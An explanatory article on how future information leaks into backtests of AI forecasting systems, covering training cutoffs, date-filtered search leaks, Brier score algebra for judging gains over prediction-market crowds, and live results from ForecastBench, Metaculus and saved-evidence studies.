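# Statistical Signs of Date Leakage in AI Forecasting Results

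## What is date leakage, and how are AI forecasts scored?

In a test of forecasting skill, date leakage is the use of information that did not yet exist on the forecast's nominal date. Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. In a young branch of AI research, they estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or a country testing a missile before the end of the year. The quickest way for researchers to test these estimates is to ask about events that have already happened, but a model may already have been exposed to the answers.

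### Why researchers test forecasters on the past

The sound way to test a forecaster is to ask it questions that have not yet resolved, record its answers and wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that works this way, with horizons from seven days to ten years. Such a test can take months or years, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a developer cannot use it to compare this week's version of a system with last week's. Developers therefore run a backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, have the system forecast them as if from an earlier date, and score the answers at once.

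Backtesting, or testing a method on past data, is routine in finance. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an essay by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, explains why it is harder with language models. An analyst can apply a trading rule ("buy companies priced below ten times last year's earnings") to old data because the rule contains no information about what happened later. A human trader can't be tested this way, because they can't forget events such as Brexit. A language model is somewhere in between, because it can be run on old data like any other software, but its training text includes news of later events.

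There are also few safe questions. The most capable models tend to have the most recent training data, so there are fewer past events to test them on, and a fair comparison of several models needs questions that postdate every model's training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, say this shortage is why some researchers use older events and instruct the model to ignore what came later.

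### Three dates on one timeline

The *as-of date* is the latest date from which the forecaster may use information. The *training cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of a model's training data. The *resolution date* is the date the outcome becomes final.

One example is the question of whether Zohran Mamdani would become mayor of New York, with an as-of date of 21 June 2025. Anthropic has published training cutoffs for its Claude models that fall before and after that date. An earlier edition of its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives March 2025 for Claude Opus 4. A later edition gives July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7.

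| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Training cutoff of Claude Opus 4 |
| 21 June 2025 | **As-of date** of the forecast |
| 24 June 2025 | Mamdani wins the Democratic primary |
| July 2025 | Training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Late September 2025 | Mayor Eric Adams ends his campaign |
| 4 November 2025 | Mamdani wins the election: **resolution date** |
| January 2026 | Training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 |

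Opus 4 suits this backtest because its training data ends before the as-of date of 21 June, while Opus 4.7 is unsuitable because its data runs past the election. Sonnet 4.5 is less clear-cut. FutureSearch reports that it cannot name the November winner without web access, but its training data may well cover the primary, which was held three days after the as-of date.

Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Sonnet 4.5 this is January 2025, six months before the end of its training data. The end of the training data is the relevant date for leakage, because even a little coverage of a result can reveal it, and developers' stated cutoffs are not always exact.

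### How later information gets in

Date leakage occurs most directly through the model's memory. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model asked today who won the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty because it learned from reports written after the tournament. The test question need not appear in the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces the leakage through ordinary text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff, since the events that decide the question also shape what journalists write.

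A system with a search tool can look the answer up. Developers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the as-of date, but pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tried this restriction on a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that went online in 2017, but its maintainers had since added launches up to 2023. Such leaks were common in their audit and made the forecasts score considerably better.

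Even a model with no memory of the period and no search tool can gain an advantage from how the questions were chosen. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is known by then. Paleka and colleagues point out that the answer can only be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have resolved yet. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Wording can also hint at the answer when researchers write questions from news reports after the fact. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless something similar had happened.

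### Recalling the outcome and recalling the evidence

Memorized information can help a model's forecast even when it doesn't include the outcome. Zhang and Stadie use "answer leakage" for recall of the outcome and "evidence leakage" for later information that merely correlates with it.

Market prices from the New York race show how much such evidence can help a forecaster. On Kalshi, a US prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price in cents is roughly the market's estimate of the probability in percent. Around 21 June, Kalshi (2025) gave Mamdani a 23% chance of winning the Democratic nomination. After he won it, Interactive Brokers (2025) reported by 7 July that only Mamdani and Adams had at least a 4% chance of becoming mayor on its own market. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor whom Mamdani had beaten in the primary, was at 3%. When Adams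 left the race five weeks before Election Day, Kalshi traders put Mamdani's chance of winning at 84%, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market traders give Mamdani 84% chance of winning*. Nobody yet knew the result, but a model whose training data ended then would still have a large advantage over a forecaster in June.

Evidence leakage is also easier to overlook. Zhang and Stadie class a question as clean if it resolves after the training cutoff, so the mayoral question counts as clean for Sonnet 4.5. But with an as-of date of 21 June, the model can still use the primary result. A researcher can prevent this by setting the as-of date at or after the training cutoff, so that the model can fairly use everything it remembers.

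Researchers want to know the *honest forecast*, the probability that the same model would have given with only the information available on the as-of date. Ye and colleagues add that no other forecast was ever useful, since nobody could have acted on any other at the time. The *inflation* of a backtest is how much leakage improves its score over what the honest forecasts would have scored.

### The Brier score

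Most studies of AI forecasting report the Brier score. Write $p$ for the forecast probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The score on one question is

$$(p - y)^2,$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time. Three possible forecasts of a Mamdani victory would score as follows.

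| Forecast | Score if he wins | Score if he loses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 84% | 0.0256 | 0.7056 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

He won, so the first column applies. Suppose a forecast without leakage would have been 20% in June. A model with full recall of the result forecasts 99% and improves its score by 0.6399. A model with information only up to Adams's withdrawal forecasts 84% and improves its score by 0.6144, or 96% as much. Evidence leakage can therefore inflate a score almost as much as answer leakage.

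A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25, because $(0.5-1)^2$ and $(0.5-0)^2$ are both 0.25. Karger and colleagues treat this as the score of an uninformed forecast, and a reader may be tempted to take anything well below it as a sign of knowledge. That is a mistake whenever one answer is commoner than the other. Let $r$ be the base rate, the share of questions that resolve "yes", and let a forecaster give the same probability $c$ every time. The average score is

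$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = (c-r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The first term on the right is zero when $c = r$, so the best constant forecast is the base rate, which scores $r(1-r)$. This score is 0.25 when yes and no are equally common and falls towards zero as one answer becomes more common than the other.

Real question sets can be very lopsided. Ye and colleagues collected 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets from the prediction market Polymarket, and 2,851 of them ended in "no". That makes $r$ about 0.168, so a forecaster who says 16.8% every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.14. For their actual test, Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting 106 "yes" and 110 "no" markets, on which always forecasting $r$ scores 0.25. A score of 0.14 would therefore be impressive on the test set, even though it takes no skill on the full set.

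Knowing the base rate in advance gives a small advantage, but an honest forecaster can often know such patterns too. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models only a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. One model with a 2011 cutoff scored an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, though it could not have known the answers. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so blind guessing gives 0.5. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the model's above-chance score to its general expectations about dates and eras, so such a score is not enough to show that a model remembers the answers.

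Brier scores also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, so scores from different question sets are not comparable. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is the better score.

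### Calibration and the crowd forecast

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. Calibration is different from accuracy. With 100 cardinals in a conclave, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which of them is more likely to win. Paleka and colleagues compare this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is worse calibrated on these 100 questions but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Calibration is also little help in detecting leakage, because a model that has memorized outcomes can be extremely well calibrated if it assigns 99% to its answers and is right 99% of the time.

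Readers of a backtest need some measure of how hard the questions looked beforehand. One such measure is the *crowd forecast*, which is the market price or the combined probability from many human forecasters, recorded before the question resolved. The *gain over the crowd* is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's on the same questions, so it is positive when the model does better.

A forecast has to be compared with the market price from its as-of date. A model that gave Mamdani a 60% chance of winning the nomination would have a Brier score of 0.16. Kalshi's price of 23% on about 21 June scores 0.593, so the model would beat it by 0.433. Fox Business' *Who will be the Democratic nominee for NYC mayor?* (2025) reported that a "yes" share cost roughly 57 cents by primary day. Against that price, which reflects three more days of news, the model's gain is only 0.025.

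### Reading scores, documents and reasoning

Three patterns in a model's scores can suggest date leakage. Its Brier score may be far better than the crowd's on the same questions. Its accuracy may fall on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. Or it may assign high probabilities to outcomes that surprised people at the time.

All three are inferences from results, but auditors can look for the leaked information directly by reading what the search tool returned. Under the rule in *OracleProto* (2026), a search result leaks if it reports something that happened after the as-of date, but schedules and predictions are allowed. Using this rule, a language model flagged 137 of 10,000 sampled results, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. Auditors can also read the model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a procedure that splits a written rationale into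 single claims and dates each one.

Direct inspection can identify the page or sentence that leaked later information, which an average score cannot. But an audit of documents won't catch what the model learned in training, and an audit of its reasoning can miss information the model used but didn't write down. Li and colleagues encountered this problem with written reasoning when they told nine models to use only information from before 2023 and to reason step by step. Models trained specifically for reasoning kept their written reasoning free of later facts 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the other models. Yet the reasoning models' Brier scores were better by 0.097 on questions from before the training cutoffs than on questions from after them, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Such a gap can have causes other than leakage, but the written reasoning showed no sign of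 the gap.

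## How far can an honest forecaster beat the crowd?

A model that scores much better than the crowd may have seen the answers, or it may just be a better forecaster. To judge which is more plausible, a reader needs to know the crowd's expected score and how much a better-informed forecaster could improve on it, both of which can be worked out with a little algebra.

All the calculations use one invented backtest of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The crowd forecast is 20% on every question, and 20 of the events happen. The model forecasts 80% for each of those 20 events and 5% for each of the other 80.

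| | 20 events that happened | 80 events that did not | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model forecast | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Crowd's Brier score | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Gain over the crowd | 0.60 | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
| Squared disagreement | 0.36 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |

### What a calibrated crowd should score

Write $c$ for the crowd forecast. If the crowd is calibrated, an event priced at $c$ happens with probability $c$. The crowd's squared error is then $(1-c)^2$ with probability $c$, and $c^2$ with probability $1-c$, which averages to

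$$c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2 = c(1-c).$$

Over a set of questions, the crowd's expected Brier score is therefore $E[c(1-c)]$, where $E$ stands for the average. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The actual score is also 0.16, because exactly 20% of the events happened.

A calibrated crowd's expected Brier score is $E[c(1-c)]$, where $c$ is the crowd's probability, and anyone can calculate it before the questions resolve. No Brier score can be lower than zero, so even a forecaster with perfect foresight can't expect to beat the crowd by more than that score. The maximum gain is 0.25 if the crowd gives every question a 50% chance, 0.16 if it gives 20%, and 0.0475 if it gives 5%.

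A calibrated crowd can still be a poor forecaster, as in the conclave example, so a better-informed model may have a lot to gain.

### A gain requires disagreement

Suppose the model's forecast $p$ is calibrated even for someone who also sees the crowd forecast. For instance, 80% of the questions where the model gives 80% and the crowd gives 20% resolve "yes". Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call this property cross-calibration. It is stricter than ordinary calibration because the model must have made full use of the information in the crowd forecast.

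For such a model, the true probability of an event, given both forecasts, is $p$. The model's expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, by the same calculation as before. The crowd's is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (p-c)^2.$$

Subtracting the model's error from the crowd's leaves

$$\text{expected gain} = E[(p-c)^2].$$

A cross-calibrated forecaster's gain over the crowd is exactly its mean squared disagreement with the crowd. Because the disagreement is squared, the forecaster cannot expect a large gain from small disagreements. The table below shows the typical disagreement (root mean square, in percentage points) that each gain requires.

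| Expected gain over the crowd | Typical disagreement needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 points |
| 0.02 | 14 points |
| 0.05 | 22 points |
| 0.10 | 32 points |
| 0.15 | 39 points |

The derivation does not require the crowd to be calibrated. The same formula gives a model's gain whether it disagrees with the crowd because it corrects for a bias in the crowd's prices or because it uses more news.

If the crowd is also calibrated, the model's disagreements with it must balance out. Events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time, so a cross-calibrated model's forecasts for them must average 20%. The example meets this condition because the model is 60 points above the crowd on 20 questions and 15 points below it on 80, which is 1,200 points in each direction. A model that gives "yes" a higher probability than a calibrated crowd does on nearly every question is wrong.

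In the example, though, the gain is 0.15 and the mean squared disagreement is only 0.09. The difference arises because the model was not calibrated on these questions. It gave 80% to events that all happened and 5% to events that never did. With $y$ again standing for the outcome, the gain on any single question is

$$(p-c)^2 + 2(p-c)(y-p).$$

The second term averages zero for a cross-calibrated model. The average is negative if the model's forecasts are too far from the crowd's, and positive if they are too close. Here it is 0.06, which accounts for the difference.

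Partial recall can have the same effect on forecasts as an honest forecaster's timidity or luck. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as moving the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Suppose the honest forecast and the crowd's were both 20% on every question, and memory moved each honest forecast three quarters of the way. The forecasts would become 80% for the events that happened and 5% for the rest, as in the example, and all of the gain over the crowd would be inflation from leakage.

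No ordinary backtest is large enough to check whether a model is cross-calibrated. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who always named the correct fifth of the probability scale, and a less informed rival. They applied an existing test that compares forecasts with outcomes for each of the 25 combinations of the two forecasters' answers. With 10,000 forecasts, the better forecaster passed only 11% of the time, because some combinations were so rare that their results were mostly due to chance. The pass rate reached 99% with five million forecasts. The identity is therefore best used as a standard for how much an ideal forecaster would gain from disagreements of a given size.

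### Testing the gain against the crowd's probabilities

A large gain could also be luck. To find out how much luck it would take, suppose that the crowd's probabilities are correct, even for someone who has seen the model's forecasts, and that the questions are independent. The gain on one question is

$$(c-y)^2 - (p-y)^2 = (p-c)(2y-p-c).$$

The outcome $y$ now has mean $c$ and variance $c(1-c)$. Putting these in gives

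$$\text{expected gain} = -(p-c)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 4(p-c)^2\,c(1-c).$$

If the crowd's forecast is correct, a forecaster who disagrees with it scores worse than the crowd on average, and the expected loss grows with the size of the disagreement.

In the example, the model should have lost by 0.09. The variances of the 100 questions add up to 4 × 0.16 × 9 = 5.76, so the total gain has a standard deviation of 2.4 and the average gain has a standard error of 0.024. The actual gain was 0.15, so

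$$z = \frac{0.15 - (-0.09)}{0.024} = 10.$$

The result is ten standard errors better than expected if the crowd was right. No other set of outcomes would have given the model a larger gain, so the exact probability of a result this good is the chance that all 20 of the events it favoured would happen and none of the other 80 would, which is $0.2^{20} \times 0.8^{80}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$.

The nearest standard method is Spiegelhalter's test, which statisticians use to check one forecaster's calibration. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the test as measuring how many standard deviations a Brier score lies from the score expected if the forecaster's probabilities were right. The crowd in the example shows no miscalibration on this test, because its expected and actual scores are both 0.16, which gives a $z$ of 0. Its prices matched the overall frequency of events but didn't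 separate the 20 that happened from the 80 that didn't. Comparing the crowd with the model reveals this lack of separation, which can't be detected by checking the crowd's calibration alone.

### Information without a source

If the crowd's prices were sound and the questions were independent, a $z$ of 10 proves that the model had information that the prices lacked, but not where that information came from. The model may have analysed public evidence better than the traders did, found news that they had missed, or learned the outcomes in training. The values of $p$, $c$ and $y$ in the formula would be the same in all three cases.

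Investigators of insider trading have the same problem with people. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched two years of Polymarket data for suspicious bets, using signs such as bet size, profit and how soon before the event the trader bet. One account first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Across 210,718 flagged combinations of trader and market, the traders won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. A high win rate is partly to be expected, because profit was one of the signs used to flag them. Mitts and Ofir also say they cannot rule out coincidence, because they have no direct evidence of what the traders knew.

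Traders can also legitimately know something the rest of the market doesn't, by working it out themselves. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts mentions Polymarket traders who built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 US presidential election. A statistical screen would not easily distinguish them from a trader with advance warning of an air strike.

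The size of the gain is better evidence about its source than $z$ is. In the example, the model cut the crowd's squared error of 0.16 by 0.15, or 94%. For an honest forecaster to do this, almost everything about these 100 events must have been predictable on the as-of date, and the crowd must have missed nearly all of it. That is hard to believe of a market where people can make money by noticing. This is still an argument from plausibility, and it depends on how well good forecasters do when they cannot know the answers.

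### When the crowd is a poor benchmark

Prediction markets are not perfectly calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before it resolved had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before resolution.

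A model can exploit such a bias without knowing anything about the events. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 20 cents a week before resolution has a real chance of about 7%. A model that answered 7% for every such contract would gain about 0.016 per question, roughly a tenth of the gain in the example. But $z$ grows with the number of questions. The model could expect a $z$ of about 3 on 100 independent contracts and about 10 on 1,000, which is the same $z$ as in the example.

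An auditor who wants to correct the prices before running the test has no single correction to apply. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined a bias known from racetracks, where bettors pay too much for outsiders. They calculated the return on Polymarket purchases below 10 cents. When every contract counted equally, buyers lost 6.3 cents per dollar, so the prices looked too high. When the researchers grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, buyers gained 4.1 cents per dollar. Results also varied by subject, with buyers losing money in politics and making money in sports, whether the researchers weighted by contract or by dollars spent.

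Thin trading is harder to deal with, because a price may reflect the opinion of very few people. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had only 47 trades in its lifetime. Le left out markets with fewer than 10 trades, so his calibration estimates don't cover the thinnest ones. The number of traders may matter less than who they are. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports a finding by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that 3.14% of Polymarket accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. A market in which none of these accounts has traded could stay wrong for a long time, and a model could beat it using only news available at the time.

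A price can also be out of date if nobody has traded for several days, which gives the model an unearned advantage. Le's Polymarket timestamps could be off by about three hours, which is enough to put a price on the wrong side of an announcement.

A model that copies the crowd forecast from the as-of date has $p = c$ and gains nothing over the crowd. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may find human forecasts in its training data or through search, so a model said to "match" human forecasters may only be repeating them. They therefore suggest measuring a system's edge over the crowd, and even giving it the past market prices openly.

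### When the questions are not independent

The standard error of 0.024 assumes that the 100 questions are unrelated. If they are related, how much that matters depends on how they are connected.

Polymarket often lists each candidate in an election as a separate question. The example could consist of 20 elections with five candidates each. The crowd gives every candidate 20%, while the model gives 80% to the eventual winner and 5% to each other candidate. Only one candidate can win each election, so the questions are no longer independent. The standard error rises slightly, to 0.027, and $z$ falls to 8.9. Naming all 20 winners by luck would still be almost impossible.

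Suppose instead that the questions fall into five groups of 20, and that a single event settles all the questions in each group. For example, a change of government might decide 20 policy questions at once. The model's forecasts and its gain of 0.15 are the same as before, but it has made only one correct bold guess, about one group. The standard error is now 0.107 and $z$ is 2.2. The chance of this result, if the crowd is right, is $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 8%.

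Paleka and colleagues give the realistic example of the November 2024 US presidential election, on which many questions about US politics and the economy in 2025 depended. A forecaster in September 2024 who treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of scoring very well on all of them. If researchers test many models with different leanings, the top scorer is likely to have been overconfident and lucky, and its score would look like that of a model whose training data included the election result.

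### Why the question mix matters

Many published results give only the model's own Brier score, without the crowd's score on the same questions. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits such a score into three parts. Sort the $n$ questions into groups that received the same forecast. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ questions with forecast $p_k$, of which a share $o_k$ resolved "yes", and let $r$ again be the base rate of the whole set. Then

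$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(o_k-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains the terms as differences between scores. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Resolution is how much that score improves when the forecaster sorts the questions into more and less likely groups and gives each group the correct probability. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for giving the groups the wrong probabilities.

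| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the example, the crowd gave every question the same forecast, so its forecasts have no resolution. The model sorted the questions perfectly, and its only error comes from forecasting 80% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. But high resolution is not always a good sign. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time also has the highest possible resolution. That forecaster's reliability penalty and Brier score are both 1.

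Uncertainty is the same for both forecasters because it depends only on the outcomes. The mix of questions can also affect resolution, as the coin flips and rare events of Paleka and colleagues illustrate. Suppose a forecaster knows only which questions are coin flips, with a 50% chance, and which are rare events, with a 5% chance. The expected score is 0.25 on each coin flip and 0.0475 on each rare event. With 50 questions of each type, the average is 0.149. With 80 coin flips and 20 rare events it is 0.21, and with 20 coin flips and 80 rare events it is 0.088, though the forecaster is equally skilled in all three cases. On the 50–50 set, the forecaster gets a resolution of 0.051 just from recognizing which events are rare.

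A crowd that gave the same 50% and 5% forecasts would have the same three scores, so the gain would be zero for every mix. This is the main advantage of comparing a model with the crowd on identical questions. Gains from different question sets are still not fully comparable, because the ceiling of $c(1-c)$ is about five times as high at 50% as at 5%.

Real results vary with the questions in the same way. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked four Claude models about Polymarket questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Scores varied much more by subject than by model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on 115 weather questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions, so reporting only the weather results would have made it look like a far better forecaster. The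 study did not compare the models with market prices, so it does not show whether the crowd found the weather questions just as easy.

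## How do leaked scores compare with scores earned on live questions?

On live questions, those still open at the time of the forecast, the strongest human and AI results of 2026 each beat the market's Brier score by about 0.02. Leaked search results have improved AI scores by as much as 0.14, but a weak forecaster with leaked information can still score worse than the crowd.

### Live results on ForecastBench

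ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Its organizers show forecasters the crowd's price as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due, and later compare the forecasts with the price on the due date. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered one set of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares their median forecast with the market, using the benchmark's public data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a squared error of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, so they improved on the crowd by 0.017, or about a sixth.

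The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, gained 0.022 over the market on a later set of questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.040. An ideal forecaster would need to disagree with the market by about 15 percentage points on a typical question to gain that much. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models.

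Cassi's system and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their scores can only be compared indirectly. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusted for question difficulty and found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.41). The Institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

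Dominus tested 527 entrants, and 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) scored significantly better, and Dominus considers this a fair reading because other people had already singled out those two. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because of its position on the same leaderboard a few weeks earlier, so the low p-value is not independent confirmation that the system can beat the market.

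### Live results on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", compete with professional forecasters. The organizers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus reported that in the January to April 2026 tournament, a team of leading bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten professionals on the same 99 questions. Zero would mean equal accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. These head-to-head scores use a different scale from the Brier score, so they can't be converted into a gain like ForecastBench's 0.022.

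Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and the human team had the better score on 64% of the questions. The bots came close overall because many of their wins were by larger margins.

An AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The rankings don't include the winner's margin over the crowd, so they are evidence that AI forecasting is competitive, but not that it is far better than the crowd's. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

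### Ordinary models on saved evidence

The leading bots are elaborate systems, while many backtests involve a single language model with a search tool. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested four such models using a method that combines the convenience of a backtest with the safety of a live test. They selected 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days, they sent queries to four commercial search services and saved the results. After the events, the models read the saved results in order and made forecasts. All four models were released before the first questions were selected, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

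The researchers removed search results that showed the question's market price, so the models couldn't copy it. The table gives scores for the last forecasts made before each event, covering the 144 questions with a final outcome.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | −0.041 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | −0.042 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | −0.044 |
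| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | −0.068 |

The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market, but it had only about half the market's resolution. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the cases where a model did much worse than the market. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

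This was a single two-week batch, and almost three quarters of its questions were about sports and culture. Still, the results suggest that how large a gain is plausible without leakage depends on the type of system. A gain of 0.02 is possible for a specialized system that can see the market price but would be surprising for an ordinary model that can't, since the best of these four was 0.04 behind the market.

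### Why beating the crowd is a weaker sign than it was

In 2024, any result that appeared to show an AI system beating good human forecasters was suspicious. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models on live questions that year, and superforecasters did significantly better than the best of them (p < 0.001). Even with news articles and the crowd's forecasts, the leading models were about as accurate as the median answer from a survey of the general public.

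AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the public's median forecast fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year as AI systems overtook it. Metaculus (2026) said in February that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters, but projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. The bots had almost matched the professionals by the end of the spring tournament.

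A backtest that shows a 2026 system slightly ahead of the crowd is therefore weak evidence of leakage. The same result from a 2024 model is suspicious, because models of that generation did much worse in live tests. An auditor needs live results for the same kind of system from about the same date. Even a few months can matter, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

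Very large gains over the crowd are still hard to explain by progress in the models. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a model tested a year later. At that pace of 0.015 a year, a system that matches the crowd today would need almost seven years to beat it by 0.10. The pace could change, but a gain of that size is well beyond what the strongest live results support.

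### Scores with leaked search results

Researchers can measure the effect of leaked information directly when they know which documents contain it. El Lahib and colleagues collected 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for each one, using the date filter to exclude pages published after the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had the language model gpt-oss-120b grade each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). They repeated the search on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

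At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had been updated since publication. Others had newer material beside the original text, such as a 2016 article with a list of related stories that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war answers a question about war before 2024.

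The researchers then tested how much the leaks helped. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, and had at least one page revealing the answer. The model forecast the same questions using different sets of pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
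| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Pages with the answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The difference in score between clean pages and strongly leaking ones is 0.134. Inflation should be smaller in an ordinary backtest with a date filter, because most of the 393 questions had no page on Google that gave the answer. The model also read the leaking pages on their own, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of clean pages. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page in the same way both times. Human reviewers who checked 134 pages gave the same grade as the model 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

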